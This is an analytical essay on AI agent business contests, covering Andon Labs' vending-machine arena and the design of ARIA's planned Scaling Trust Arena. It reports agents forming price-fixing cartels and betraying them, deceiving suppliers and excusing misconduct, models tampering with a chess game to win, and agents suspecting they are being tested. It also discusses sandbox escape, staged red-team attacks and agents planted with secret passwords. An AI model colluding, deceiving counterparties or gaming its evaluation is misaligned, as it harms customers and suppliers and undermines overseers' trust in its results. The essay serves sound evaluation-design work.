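Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, has run the longest series of tests in which language-model agents compete in business. According to its *Vending-Bench 2* page, an agent in the solo test gets $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and is scored on the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with complaints, and some suppliers try to cheat it. TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

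In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money. The agents know their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which models they are.

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the arena. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the newer model joined cartels less often and showed none of its predecessors' deceptive behaviour, but also earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier models and described how it made excuses for its misconduct.

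In the July round, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it undercut the cartel by lowering its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

The agents faced a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a $65 profit. If one charges $2.14 and wins every customer, it makes $192 and the others make nothing. Real customers wouldn't all switch for a cent, but each agent is still tempted to undercut the others, and one that expects its rivals to do so has good reason to act first.

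The next table compares how the models did alone and in the arena.

| Round and model | Alone | In the arena |
|---|---|---|
| **July: GPT-5.6 Sol** | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| **July: Claude Opus 5** | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| **July: Kimi K3** | – | about $3,200 |
| **September: GPT-6 Sol** | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| **September: Claude Opus 5.5** | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| **September: Grok 4.7** | $10,537 | $7,930 |

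In both rounds, a Claude model and a rival swapped ranks between the solo test and the arena. The gaps in the arena were small and solo results vary a lot between runs, so the reversals may be due to chance. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest balance in the July contest, but the $11,182 it cites is the model's solo score.

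Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the September round, the latest in the arena, the three models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 earned less on its own than Opus 5 had, so deceit didn't guarantee success.

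Four games are too few to show that these models never collude. If a group of agents formed a cartel in one game out of four on average, there would still be a 32% chance of seeing no cartel in four games (0.75^4). The agents could also signal each other through their prices, as Southampton's programs did through their opening moves, and a search of their emails would miss those signals.

### Entrants that recognise the arena

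In earlier tournaments, people usually found the flaws in an arena and wrote programs to exploit them. The University of Michigan team, for example, worked out how to block its rivals' first-day orders, and its agent carried out the plan. A language-model agent can find a flaw its makers never looked for during the contest itself. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, found in 2025 that some models facing a much stronger chess program tried to win by tampering with the game.

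These entrants can also suspect that they are being tested. Developers repeatedly reported such suspicions in 2026 in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model it examined before release very often considered that it might be in an evaluation.

Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the vending test's published paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The article also reports that the model suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt and took customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, because suppliers may cheat or go out of business and customers may demand refunds, according to the test's description.

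Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came 12th. Suspicion may have made it too cautious, but the model could simply be worse at this kind of business. Axelrod's entrants prepared for his second tournament by reading about the first. Organisers who publish their rules must now expect future models to learn them in training, even if nobody plans to enter those models.

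Test awareness makes both good and bad behaviour harder to interpret. An agent may behave better than it would in a real shop if it thinks someone is grading its honesty, but it may also see no harm in cheating suppliers it thinks are imaginary. The lack of cartels in September could therefore mean that the newer models are less inclined to fix prices, or that they guessed what the testers were looking for.

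Andon Labs has since moved to real businesses with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, having spent only $65 per business on advertising.

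An agent that left the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three, much as an idle entry would have beaten most finalists in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Using real money and real customers doesn't fix a scoring rule that rewards inactivity. A longer contest might fix it in this case, because 77 hours is very little time for a new business to recover what it spends on finding customers.

### What the cartels are evidence of

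The vending cartels can be read as a warning about real markets. Once the agents could email their competitors, they proposed price-fixing without being told to. Companies that use such agents will also want profit, and many may give them little other guidance. Agents can organise a cartel more easily than human managers can, because they can contact every rival in seconds.

The test may instead have produced the cartels. Andon Labs scores agents only on the money they end with. In the simulated year, no competition authority can fine them and no owner can go to prison. People bluff and betray one another in board games without doing the same at work, and a model that identifies the simulation as a game may likewise act in ways it would not in a real business. Since some simulated suppliers also cheat, an agent could treat deceit as allowed by the rules.

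The scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same goal behaved differently. Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors, and the September models formed none, so training evidently matters too. But these differences don't show how any of the models would behave with the instructions a careful company would give. The July agreement is also poor evidence of harm to customers, because the agent that wrote it undercut it immediately.

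The organisers could help settle the matter by replaying the same games with one added sentence telling the agents that price-fixing is illegal and that their owners are liable for it. If the cartels disappeared, the main danger would be owners who give an agent a profit target and nothing else. If the cartels survived, or if the agents stopped writing about prices but charged just as much, the case for a wider warning would be much stronger. The organisers would have to compare the prices customers paid as well as the emails, because a price-fixing agreement that the agents don't keep costs customers little.

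Until someone runs that experiment, the results support a narrower warning. An owner who tells an agent only to maximise profit can't assume it will obey the law or treat suppliers honestly. A good record from one version of a model is also weak evidence of how the next version will behave.

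## Designing an arena for agents that negotiate and pay

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, is planning a contest for agents that do business with one another. *Scaling Trust*, the programme's web page, describes the Scaling Trust Arena, a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA expects the arena to open in early 2027.

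### Two kinds of entrant

ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), issued in March, seeks a partner to build and run the Arena and proposes rules for it. In each session, several agents receive a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on revealing certain data. A standard entrant gets one score for completing its task (utility) and another for keeping to its policies (security). A red team's only goal is to make another agent break a policy, so stopping that agent from finishing its task doesn't count. ARIA also plans to enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team.

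One of the sample challenges shows why ARIA wants two scores. Two agents each hold a private list and earn points for finding the entries that appear on both, but they lose points if either learns anything more. Suppose each list has 100 names, five of them shared. The agents would find all five matches by swapping lists, but each would reveal 95 other names. They could avoid that by sharing nothing, but then they would find no matches.

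Cryptographers already have a solution, called private set intersection, and ARIA wants to see whether agents work out that they need it. Judging the result could be difficult, because an insecure exchange can look safe in a transcript. For example, an agent might send a scrambled code for each name, but if the same name always produces the same code, the other agent can scramble every likely name and look for matches.

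ARIA tentatively set aside £250,000 a quarter to split among the active challenges, plus a grand prize of £1 million for each season. Its current page lists only a "multi-million pound prize pool".

Entrants may attack the Arena itself as well as one another. ARIA lists four such threats: agents that break out of their sandbox (the sealed environment they run in), sock puppets on the leaderboard, theft of rivals' strategies or code, and attempts to overload the servers. A Safety Oversight Committee would give independent opinions on matters such as rule changes and the disclosure of flaws. ARIA's earlier programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), would have given outsiders more power by having a board from universities, industry and civil society adjudicate rule changes. With £1 million at stake, entrants will want to know whether an independent body can overrule the organisers or only advise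 them.

### From software to a physical economy

In March ARIA planned to start with a purely digital Arena in October 2026, add simulations of the physical world, and bring in robots later if they made the tests better or more realistic. ARIA's archived notice of the call gives the opening as the third quarter of 2026. ARIA has since chosen three partners (Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design), moved the opening to early 2027 and centred the plan on the physical economy. It has released an initial specification and is collecting comments on its Discord server. In a November podcast episode, Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026), programme director Alex Obadia was still discussing what secure dealings between agents would require.

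Andon Labs has relevant experience from its vending-machine contests. It has also tested robots on household delivery tasks, according to AI Engineer.

A physical economy can test things that a simulation's designers might leave out, such as a delivery that arrives damaged or a sensor that someone has tampered with. Its main drawback is that organisers can't repeat it often. If each run takes three months, they get four results a year, and all the organisations in a run share the same customers and accidents. A simulated economy could run hundreds of times in the same period. ARIA's thesis proposed offering a detailed simulation alongside a physical site, mainly so that teams anywhere could take part. Organisers could also check their results by running the same agents in both and comparing the rankings.

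ARIA paid for 14 short preparatory projects between December 2025 and February 2026. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists their topics, which range from adversarial games to digital identity for robots. In one project, Samuele Marro and his colleagues had pairs of language-model agents negotiate contracts and turn them into smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out the agreed terms automatically. Marro says in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that nobody can undermine this enforcement. That may be nearly true of a payment between two accounts, but a smart contract can't verify that a parcel contains what the seller promised, so in a physical economy someone still has to check.

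### Turning two scores into one

ARIA wants to plot utility and security on the same graph, but a grand prize needs a single ranking. The next table shows two ways to combine the two scores, using three imaginary agents.

| Agent | Utility | Security | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless** | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| **Balanced** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| **Idle** | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

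If organisers add the scores, the careless agent wins and the idle one gets 83% of the winning score. If they multiply them, as DARPA did in the Cyber Grand Challenge, the balanced agent wins and the idle one scores zero.

But the careless agent can improve its product by skipping sessions at random. If it takes part in a share x of the sessions, its utility is x and its security is 1 − 0.8x, because it breaks no policies while it sits out. Its score is then

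x(1 − 0.8x),

which peaks at 0.3125 when x is 0.625. The careless agent would beat the balanced one without becoming any safer in the deals it makes.

Organisers can prevent this by multiplying within each session and then averaging. A skipped session then scores zero, so the careless agent can't score above 0.20. DARPA similarly scored each program in each round before adding up the results. In some sessions, walking away should be the correct answer, for example when the seller is a fraud, and an agent that refuses the deal should get full marks for utility.

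Multiplying utility by security also goes wrong if utility is profit, because profit can be negative. An agent with a utility of −0.5 and perfect security would score −0.5, while one with the same loss and a security of 0.2 would score −0.1. A business that was losing money could improve its score by breaking its policies. Businesses could easily be in that position, since all 15 in Andon Labs' 77-hour trial lost money. Organisers could count every loss as zero, but then all 15 would have tied.

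An owner might prefer to subtract the damage done by each breach from the agent's utility. If a breach does damage c, on the same scale as utility, the careless agent scores 1 − 0.8c and the balanced one scores half that, 0.5 − 0.4c. The careless agent is the best choice when c is below 1.25 and the idle one is best when c is above it, so the balanced agent never comes first.

The right choice therefore depends on how much damage a breach does, which differs greatly between a lunch order and a bank transfer. This is a good reason to publish both scores, as ARIA intends, so that buyers can apply their own figure for c. The product, calculated for each session, seems a reasonable rule for the prize, but it shouldn't replace the two scores.

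### How many attackers to let in

The share of sessions that include a red team also affects which agents win. Suppose a warning sign, such as a request to hurry, appears in 80% of attacks and 5% of honest deals. If half of all sessions include an attacker, 94% of the deals with the warning sign are attacks (0.40 ÷ 0.425), so refusing them all is sensible. If only one deal in 1,000 is an attack, the same rule turns away about 62 honest partners for every attacker it stops.

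An arena full of attackers would therefore favour agents that are too suspicious for ordinary business, while one with a realistic number of attackers would need a huge number of sessions to measure security. Organisers can avoid both problems by separately measuring how often an agent gives in to attackers and how often it refuses honest partners. Anyone can then calculate how the agent would do at a given rate of attack. This works only if agents can't tell which kind of session they are in, so red teams should sometimes have to make honest deals.

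### Attacks staged by friends

If security is the share of attacks that an agent resists, its makers can raise the score by arranging for friends to attack it badly. Suppose an agent resists 40% of real attacks, and friends stage half of the attacks that count. It resists all of the staged ones, so its apparent score is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

Counting each red team equally doesn't solve the problem if friends can register as several teams. Suppose an agent resists every attack from two friendly red teams, but only 50% and 30% of attacks from two others. The average is again 70%, but the lowest result is 30%, and adding more friendly teams can't raise it.

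Ranking agents by their lowest result penalises those that face more red teams. Take an agent with a 90% chance of resisting each attack. If ten red teams each attack it 20 times, there is a 76% chance that at least one team succeeds four or more times, which would put the agent's lowest result at 80% or less. Organisers would have to give every agent the same number of red teams and sessions, or use the lowest result only to choose which agents to test further.

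Teams can also cheat by entering a weak agent with a secret password that makes it break its policies. Their own red team then pretends to discover the password and collects a reward. DARPA defended against a similar scheme by giving credit only for attacks on its own original programs, but that wouldn't work in an arena where all the targets come from entrants. Organisers could instead pay red teams only for breaking agents that have done well at their tasks, which would make a deliberately weak agent harder to build. They could also pay for attacks on their own baseline agent.

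Having the red team take points from its victim instead would not prevent staged attacks between entries from the same group if the grand prize depends on the best single score. The group's total would stay the same, but it could still improve its chance of winning by sacrificing one entry to help another, as Southampton did in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest.

### How many sessions a fair comparison takes

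Suppose one agent breaks its policies in 2% of sessions and another in 4%. If a breach costs £500, that is an average loss of £10 a session for the first and £20 for the second. For an agent that makes £15 a session, this is the difference between profit and loss. The number of sessions each agent needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two breach rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equally good agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800.

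If computing costs £5 a session, testing 40 agents 1,140 times each would cost £228,000, almost as much as the quarter's prizes. In its thesis, ARIA says that organisers may repeat challenges to reach statistical significance, but it doesn't say how often.

Organisers can run fewer sessions if they give both agents the same attacks, much as the poker organisers dealt the same cards twice. In the best case, every attack that beats the safer agent also beats the other one, and about 390 sessions for each agent are enough. The saving is smaller if the agents have different weaknesses, and it disappears if the attacker changes its messages in reply to what each agent does, because the two agents no longer face the same attack.

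Comparing many agents at once creates false alarms. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally secure, tests at the 5% significance level would still find a difference in about two of the pairs. An accurate leaderboard would list agents as tied when the tests can't separate them, though a tie is awkward when £1 million depends on the ranking. Organisers could use most of their sessions to test the leading few agents, which would make them easier to separate.

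Many agents will have no recorded breaches, but this does not show that they are safe. An agent with a true breach rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of having no breaches in 300 sessions (0.99^300), so 300 clean sessions are good evidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. But an agent with a rate of 0.5% would have a clean record 22% of the time, and at that rate an owner who makes 10,000 payments a year would suffer about 50 breaches.

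These calculations assume that sessions are independent, which they won't be if the same red team runs many of them. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the number of sessions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of sessions per red team and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 20 sessions per team and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and the 1,140 sessions become about 3,300.

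### An attacker who learns

That correction still assumes an agent's breach rate is fixed, but against an attacker who learns, the rate can jump from almost zero to 100% between one session and the next.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance in each session of discovering a trick that works every time from then on. There is a 22% chance that the attacker doesn't discover it in 300 sessions, so the agent has no recorded breaches. The usual calculation would then predict at most about three breaches in the next 300 sessions. The average would actually be about 145, because every session after the discovery is a breach.

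In this example, the time the attacker needs to find the trick is the useful figure. Organisers should also let red teams continue after a success, to see whether the agent or its owner notices and stops the losses. An agent that loses one payment and then blocks the attacker is much safer than one that loses 145, but a test that ends at the first breach would give them the same result.

The number of separate red teams matters too. If 20 equally skilled teams each make 300 attempts and all fail, the 6,000 failures would suggest a breach rate below 0.05%, provided the attempts were independent. Counting one result per team rules out only a success rate above about 14% among such teams, because 0.86^20 is about 5%. Adding teams that think differently is therefore more useful than giving the same teams more attempts.

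### What to publish, and when

ARIA wants anyone to be able to download its single-agent benchmarks, which have no live opponents, and to see results and transcripts "at some point". The Cyber Grand Challenge supports this openness, because secrecy about its performance score confused some teams without preventing loopholes, and public data let an outsider check how well the scoring had worked. ARIA also argues that people shouldn't rely on security tools that nobody has been allowed to attack.

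The case for hidden tests is that entrants tune their agents to whatever the organisers show them, as may have happened in the Concordia contest. Later models may also be trained on published transcripts and so recognise the challenges.

Organisers can address much of both arguments by publishing the scoring formula and sample sessions while keeping the actual names, prices and attacks secret until they have used them. LMSYS (2024), a research group, ran a public game in which people tried to manipulate chatbots. It released its code immediately and planned to release the data after a short delay to give developers time to respond.

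ARIA's thesis proposes opening material by default after 60 days, while the Arena takes its official snapshot every quarter. If the 60 days run from each session, a transcript from the first day of the quarter becomes public about a month before the snapshot, giving rivals time to copy a successful agent or prepare an attack on it. Starting the 60 days at the snapshot would avoid this.

ARIA also intends to ask contestants to publish their code, and where relevant their model weights, after competing. Other teams could then build on the winning agent, but attackers could also practise on a copy of it, as researchers did with KataGo. Such attacks are useful during a research programme but could harm a company that already uses the agent to pay its suppliers, so organisers should give red teams time with the code before anyone depends on it.

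### Real money or tokens

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent economies partly by their permeability, or how freely they connect with the human economy. A contest that uses tokens with no outside value is almost impermeable, while one that sells real products to the public is highly permeable.

Trading with real customers for real money can produce some kinds of evidence that a simulation can't. Customers can complain, return goods or go elsewhere for reasons that no designer thought of. No formula sets their demand, so entrants can't win by discovering one, as they did with suppliers' prices in the 2003 supply chain game. Agents also have less reason to think that the people they are cheating are imaginary.

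However, real sales let teams buy a better score. Suppose the £1 million grand prize goes to the most profitable business, and a team's friends spend £20,000 in its shop. Even if the team never gets that money back, the spending pays off if it raises the team's chance of winning by more than two percentage points. Organisers would struggle to tell these friends from enthusiastic customers. They could count only the first £50 or so from each customer, but then they would have to check customers' identities as well as entrants'.

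With tokens, organisers control how much money exists, so nobody can bring in more from outside. They can also let a red team empty every account, restore the balances and run the same economy again with one rule changed. A successful theft of real money raises the legal question of who bears the loss. ARIA told bidders that it was willing to explore sharing liability with its partner or protecting the partner in other ways, but warned that this might not be possible.

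Tokens are worth stealing if entrants can exchange them for prizes. At a rate of 1,000 tokens to the pound, a thief who takes 5 million tokens gains £5,000. This can be useful, because it gives attackers a realistic motive without putting the public's money at risk. Tokens seem the better choice for the security tests. Organisers could keep real sales for a smaller trial of agents that have survived those tests, to find out whether they can also run a business.

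### Who may enter

ARIA wants teams of widely varying skill from anywhere in the world to be able to take part, and in its thesis it promises computing credits and other help for smaller teams. Open entry matters most for red teams. About 50 people did most of the attacking in Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, and the organisers could hardly have picked them in advance. Some skilled attackers also prefer to work under a pseudonym and would stay away if they had to send a passport scan first.

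But free entry and a large prize make sock puppets profitable. An extra identity that raises a team's chance of winning £1 million by half a percentage point is worth £5,000. An entry fee high enough to remove that incentive would exclude most students and hobbyists. If the £1 million were split into 20 prizes of £50,000, with a limit of one per team, the same increase in the chance of winning one would be worth £250, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

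Identity checks would probably have exposed the invented student Constantin Ionescu, but not a real friend who agreed to enter on a team's behalf.

Organisers could let anyone practise and attack without an identity check, but require one before an entrant receives money or its results affect someone else's official score. A pseudonymous attacker could still report a new trick, which the organisers would then test against every agent. This keeps unverified accounts from deciding who wins, but it is less realistic because the organisers' copy of the attack won't adapt as its inventor would.

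### Whether to ban collusion

Organisers have good reasons to ban collusion. A ranking means little if some entrants are secretly working for others, and honest teams may leave if they think the result is fixed. A contest that rewards cartels could also produce tools for running them. ARIA acknowledges in its thesis that teaching agents cryptography might help them collude against people.

However, a ban on collusion is hard to enforce and may hide the behavior researchers most need to see. Agents can arrive at high prices without any human plan, and if the rules threaten disqualification, they may stop mentioning prices in their messages. A separate track for collusion, as in the supply chain negotiation league, lets researchers observe it directly. ARIA has told applicants that it is interested in how agents in the Arena behave as a group, which would be hard to study if the rules penalized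 every sign of cooperation.

Much of the conflict disappears if the rules distinguish people from agents. Organisers can forbid teams from making secret arrangements with each other before or during the contest, and still let their agents make any deals they like in some sessions. To measure the effect, they could run the same market with and without private messages. If drinks that cost £1.50 wholesale sell for £1.80 without messages and £2.15 with them, private messages cost customers 35p a bottle. Organisers should also compare both prices with the price in a market where each agent's owner has told it to compete, because agents can signal to each other through prices alone.

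Smart contracts make this experiment more urgent. In the simplified version of Andon Labs' July market, a seller gained $127 a day by undercutting its partners in the cartel. If a smart contract had held a deposit of more than $127 from each agent, and had confiscated it as soon as that agent's price fell below the agreed level, an agent that cheated for a day would have lost money. The technology that Marro's team developed to help agents trust one another could hold a cartel together in the same way. An arena that tests such contracts should therefore count the harm to customers as well as the benefit to the agents that sign them.

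### When to change the rules

ARIA plans to decide every quarter whether to add or retire challenges. Frequent changes stop entrants from tuning their agents to one set of tasks, and they let organisers fix mistakes such as the one that caused the first-day rush in the supply chain trading game. A challenge may also become too easy within a few months because language-model agents improve so quickly.

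Stable rules make it possible to measure progress, another of ARIA's stated goals. They also help small teams, which may not be able to rebuild an agent every three months. Rule changes can also favour particular entrants, and teams with a lot of money at stake will lobby for changes that suit them.

One solution is to keep some challenges fixed, replace the others and run the same baseline agent on both. This helps show whether lower scores come from harder challenges or weaker agents. Using several old agents as baselines would be better, since a new challenge may happen to suit any one of them badly.

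This only works if the old agents still run. ARIA doesn't want the Arena to host entrants' agents. Leaving hosting to the teams saves money and lets them build their agents however they like. But organisers can't rerun an agent that lives on someone else's server, and they can't be sure that the same program has played all season or that no person is helping it. Without the programs, they can't use empirical game analysis to test which agents would do well against a different field. Organisers could require finalists to hand over a working copy before the last round, and build the baselines on models with public weights, which no company can withdraw.

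Organisers may still need to change a rule mid-season, for example if an entrant finds a way to create tokens from nothing. They could announce in advance that they will fix such a flaw at once, pay a fixed reward for reporting it and cancel any points gained from it. A team that finds the flaw must then choose between a certain reward and an advantage it may lose. If secretly using the flaw would raise the team's chance of winning the £1 million prize by ten percentage points, with a 50% chance of being caught, doing so is worth about £50,000, and a £1,000 reward would probably not persuade the team to report it.
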